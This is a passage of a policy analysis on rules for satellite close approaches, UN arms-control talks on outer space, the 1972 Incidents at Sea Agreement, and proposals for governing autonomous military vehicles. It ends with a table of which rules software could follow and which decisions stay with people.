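Diplomats have discussed more general rules for years. Project Ploughshares (2025) reports that an earlier UN working group showed growing interest in notification and consultation before a state approaches a foreign satellite. Advance notice makes an approach easier to interpret. In the earlier invented example, an operator that gave notice and kept to its plan was about a tenth as likely to be attacking as one about which nothing more was known.

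The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggests using an existing channel, Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which states share information about their space activities as far as is feasible and practicable, and the UN distributes it. This would reach more governments than a notice on a national website. But the wording makes it easy for a reluctant state to withhold information by deciding that disclosure isn't practicable.

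Intelligence agencies have a reason to resist announcing close approaches, since a target that knows another craft is coming can move away or stop transmitting. But amateur observers and tracking companies already expose many of these movements, and a notice could give the path without the purpose. An attacker could also announce a harmless approach, but other operators could still compare the craft's actual path with the published one. If it departed from that path, they would have reason to contact its operator or move their own craft before they knew its purpose.

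In *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, Louis Reitmann offers UN delegates draft text under which states would publish the timing and trajectory of close approaches in defence tests and exercises. An intelligence satellite approaching a foreign target could fall outside this rule, because its government could say that the approach was neither a test nor an exercise.

Reitmann would also require the target owner's agreement before docking or capture. This adds little to existing law, since states keep jurisdiction over their satellites and others have no right to physically interfere with them. Writing the rule down would still help, because contact is easier to define than a threatening approach.

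The Secure World Foundation asks states to refrain from close approaches that are neither agreed nor coordinated. That would rule out the uninvited approaches that Russia, China and the United States make, so each would lose a source of intelligence. A strict consent rule could also block the removal of debris whose owner is unknown. An exception for unidentified debris would solve this, but a state might then use the exception to approach an object whose owner was unwilling to come forward.

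### Why a fixed distance works badly

Albert Wohlstetter and Brian Chow proposed in 1986 that the United States and the Soviet Union divide the geostationary belt into American and Soviet zones. Each side could then scrutinise any of the other's satellites that entered its zone without coordination, and act in self-defence if one seemed threatening. Chow later proposed putting a *keep-out zone* around each protected satellite instead, because many more countries were using the belt.

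The law is an obstacle to keep-out zones around satellites. A state controls its own satellite but can't claim the space around it, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits national appropriation. It can tell others not to touch the satellite, but it has no clear right to stop them from coming near. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a keep-out zone would stop a determined attacker.

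A zone could still be useful as a signal to ask questions. Many countries have air defence identification zones off their coasts, where they expect approaching aircraft to identify themselves even though the airspace is international. A similar zone in orbit could give earlier warning and a basis for diplomatic pressure. But responding to an entry with a phone call is much safer than sending a guard craft towards the visitor, as in the earlier example of two guards.

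Minimum distances based on station positions can also treat a familiar neighbour and a suspected eavesdropper alike. In October 2017 Luch, the suspected eavesdropper, moved along the geostationary belt to 38.0° east, near the French-Italian satellite Athena-Fidus at 37.8°. The move took less than a week and only about 5 m/s of delta-v. A difference of 0.2° in this orbit is about 150 km, but at one point the two satellites came within 12.5 km of each other. The Pakistani communications satellite Paksat 1R was also stationed at 38.0°, and France didn't complain about it.

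In low orbit, a safe distance depends on how large a burn the visiting satellite can make. To give the target one orbit's warning, about 96 minutes, a visiting satellite in the same orbit that can make a 6 m/s burn would have to stay about 100 km away, and one that can make a 60 m/s burn about 1,000 km away. A single limit would be too short for the second satellite or needlessly long for the first, and outside observers rarely know how large a burn a satellite can make.

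A better rule would limit the visitor's path. For example, it could require a path that, without further burns, would keep the visitor at least 5 km from the target for the next 24 hours. This would prohibit an unsafe approach from far away but allow a careful inspection nearby. It wouldn't prevent an attack that began with a new burn, but the attacker would first have to leave a path that everyone had accepted as safe.

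### Can anyone check compliance?

Checking the visiting satellite's path would require accurate data. An error of 4 millimetres per second in its speed along its orbit leads to a position error of about a kilometre after a day. The visitor's own navigation system may be accurate enough, but public orbital data usually aren't. In geostationary orbit, two satellites several kilometres apart can appear as a single point of light to ground telescopes. The visitor can also choose an approach with poor lighting.

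It is harder still to verify what a satellite is for. Samson cites a 2024 report by a UN group of government experts, which suggested monitoring how states use dual-use systems as well as assessing the systems' characteristics. She proposes focusing on higher-risk areas, such as the space around sensitive military satellites in geostationary orbit.

Software can help by learning each satellite's *pattern of life* (its usual sequence of drifting, holding position and moving) and flagging departures from it. Luch occupied more than 20 positions in its first eight years, so moving next to another satellite is normal for it. A detector trained only on Luch's history could miss the approaches that worry other operators. States would also need to agree on what behaviour is acceptable, whether or not it is usual for a given satellite.

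### Hotlines and hidden passengers

Some useful rules are easier to check. Reitmann suggests that every operator, including armed forces, publish contact details through a UN hub and promptly acknowledge messages. Anyone could test compliance by sending a message and waiting for a reply. In early 2022, China and the United States disagreed about whether China had tried to make contact over the Starlink encounters. A record of messages and acknowledgments could have settled that part of the dispute.

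A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call would also be too slow for an approach that takes 100 seconds. A hotline is most useful earlier, while a satellite is still matching orbits, or afterwards, when a government has to decide whether a collision was deliberate. An automatic acknowledgement would at least show that a message had arrived, even if officials hadn't yet agreed on an answer.

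Under another proposal, states registering a satellite would disclose any smaller satellites it carries, called *sub-satellites*. They would also announce each release in advance. Such notice might have eased suspicion of the object that Kosmos 2543 released in 2020.

Declaring releases could make attacks much easier to recognise. In the invented example, seeing a satellite release an object towards its target raised the estimated chance of an attack to 47%. If operators declared nine out of ten innocent releases and attackers declared none, an undeclared release would raise it to about 90%. But forgetting to file a notice would also become more dangerous, because an innocent operator would look much more like an attacker. An attacker might also declare its projectile as an inspection craft. Trackers could usually confirm that a satellite had released something, but not what was still inside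 it.

### The UN working group

The main forum for these proposals is a UN working group on the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS). UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* sets out its mandate. The group replaced two earlier ones with overlapping tasks. It is due to meet in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028 and then make recommendations.

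Procedural disputes took up the whole first session of the talks in April 2025 and the first day of the next session in July, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Remarks for WG on “Disruptive Technologies and their Implications for Conflict”* (2025). Delegates then agreed on two tracks, one for possible legally binding obligations and the other for voluntary norms.

The tracks reflect an old disagreement. Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in space and using force against satellites, while the United States and many of its partners prefer to begin with voluntary measures. Reitmann explains in *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2025) that supporters of a treaty argue only binding guarantees can stop weapons from spreading in orbit. Critics point out that the current proposal has no verification system and doesn't cover uninvited approaches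 or ground-based anti-satellite weapons.

National interests make compromise harder. Russia and China fear American missile interceptors in orbit, while the United States wants to keep its missile defence options open. In 2025 the United States and Israel opposed even the annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The European Union takes a middle position, telling a separate UN disarmament conference in August 2026 that it wanted norms alongside future binding agreements (The Brussels Times, *EU warns of rising threats in space*, 2026).

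Rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO) were on the agenda for the session of 6–10 July 2026. Britain held a side event on the subject, and Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at another event. PhilSA, the Philippine space agency, says the country argued that timely notification of "aerospace flight activities" already follows from due regard. Participants' published accounts contain positions and draft wording, but no agreed rule on RPO. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense report, described the results of the talks' second year as "arguably very little".

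Rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO) are due to return to the agenda at the end of 2027. Reitmann recommends that states combine smaller measures in the meantime instead of waiting for agreement on one treaty. For close approaches, they could define which operations are threatening, improve registration and set up crisis contacts. Technical experts could draft standards for governments to adopt nationally before the whole UN agrees. This seems more promising than another general statement about responsible behaviour, but it would not affect the most worrying approaches if Russia, China and the United States all ignored the standards.

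### What navies agreed

Samson suggests that states hold talks like those that led to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and aircraft had been flying mock attacks over ships. The two governments agreed that a ship watching another should keep far enough away to avoid a collision and should not hamper the other ship. Crews were not to aim weapons at passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side would give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea.

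The agreement sets no minimum distance. The Soviet side wanted one, but the negotiators left the judgement to commanders. The two navies also agreed to meet regularly, which let officers discuss incidents in private before politicians had to defend them in public. Dangerous encounters became less common, although relations were also improving. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union considered its own.

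More than 20 navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. It is voluntary and similarly advises against simulated attacks. It also sets out common signals and radio phrases for ships that meet unexpectedly, so a captain can explain a manoeuvre to a crew that speaks another language.

Both documents are written as if someone is in command nearby. The 1972 agreement defines aircraft as manned craft, excluding spacecraft, and warships as having a commissioned commander and a crew. On a literal reading, the American MQ-9 that a Russian fighter struck in 2023 was not an aircraft under the agreement, and a drone boat would not be a warship.

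### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In *AI and International Stability*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an *international autonomous incidents agreement* to fill this gap. It would apply the 1972 approach to military vehicles that act autonomously, especially at sea and in the air. It would aim to reduce accidental escalation and uncertainty about whether a person intended what a vehicle did.

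Because of that uncertainty, a government may mistake a software error for an order, or give an order and later blame the software. If states accepted responsibility for their autonomous vehicles' conduct whatever the cause, blaming the software would be less useful. States could then investigate the cause without first arguing about who had to stop the behaviour.

The proposal has not yet become an agreement. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though not Russia or China. It calls for testing and for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it has no rules for encounters between two countries' vehicles.

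UN talks on autonomous weapons have also stalled. They ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The 128 participating countries will keep talking until 2028. Because the talks are about weapons, even a treaty might not cover how two unarmed drones should pass each other. An incidents agreement could be easier to reach, because governments could accept it without giving up any weapon.

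### Which rules a machine could follow

Software can follow a rule if its developers can express the rule using quantities the vehicle can measure. Many of the 1972 prohibitions meet this test. A program can stop a gun from turning towards a nearby ship, for example, but "good seamanship" would be much harder to program. The table applies the same test to rules for close approaches.

| Rule | What software could do | What people would still have to decide |
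|---|---|---|
| Keep to the published path | Compare the vehicle's position with the plan and correct it | What to publish, and which emergencies justify leaving the path |
| Stay passively safe | Reject any burn that would put the vehicle on a collision path | How much tracking error to allow for |
| Make no contact without consent | Hold position until it receives a valid authorisation | Who owns the target, and whether the owner has really agreed |
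| Don't aim weapons at others | Block certain directions and settings | Whether a laser, robotic arm or jammer counts as a weapon |
| Answer calls | Acknowledge the message and send the current plan | Whether to explain the mission or promise to leave |
| Show due regard and make no threats | Follow specific limits based on these duties | How the approach will look to the other government |

Current AI models can understand and produce the standard radio phrases, so the main difficulty is now whether a program has the authority to make commitments. If a program tells a Chinese captain that an American drone will turn away, the captain needs to know whether the US Navy will honour that promise. An agreement could limit software to a short list of binding messages, such as "holding position" and "withdrawing", and require a person to handle everything else.

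Another way to divide the work between software and people is to pause during the approach, as commercial servicing missions do. Software could fly a satellite to an agreed stopping point, but a person would have to approve each move closer. If the link failed, the satellite would wait on a safe path or withdraw. This would suit an inspection lasting days, but a guard craft with only 100 seconds to respond could not wait for approval.

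States could adopt some of these rules without an agreement. An American satellite that stays on a passively safe path is less likely to hit a Russian one whatever Russia's software does. But a rule about who withdraws from a stand-off is a convention, so both sides would have to adopt it.

A rival can also exploit a predictable rule by repeatedly driving away a satellite that always withdraws. The satellite's operator could let the software withdraw once, then require a person to decide what to do if the rival's spacecraft followed. The rival could then count on only the first withdrawal.
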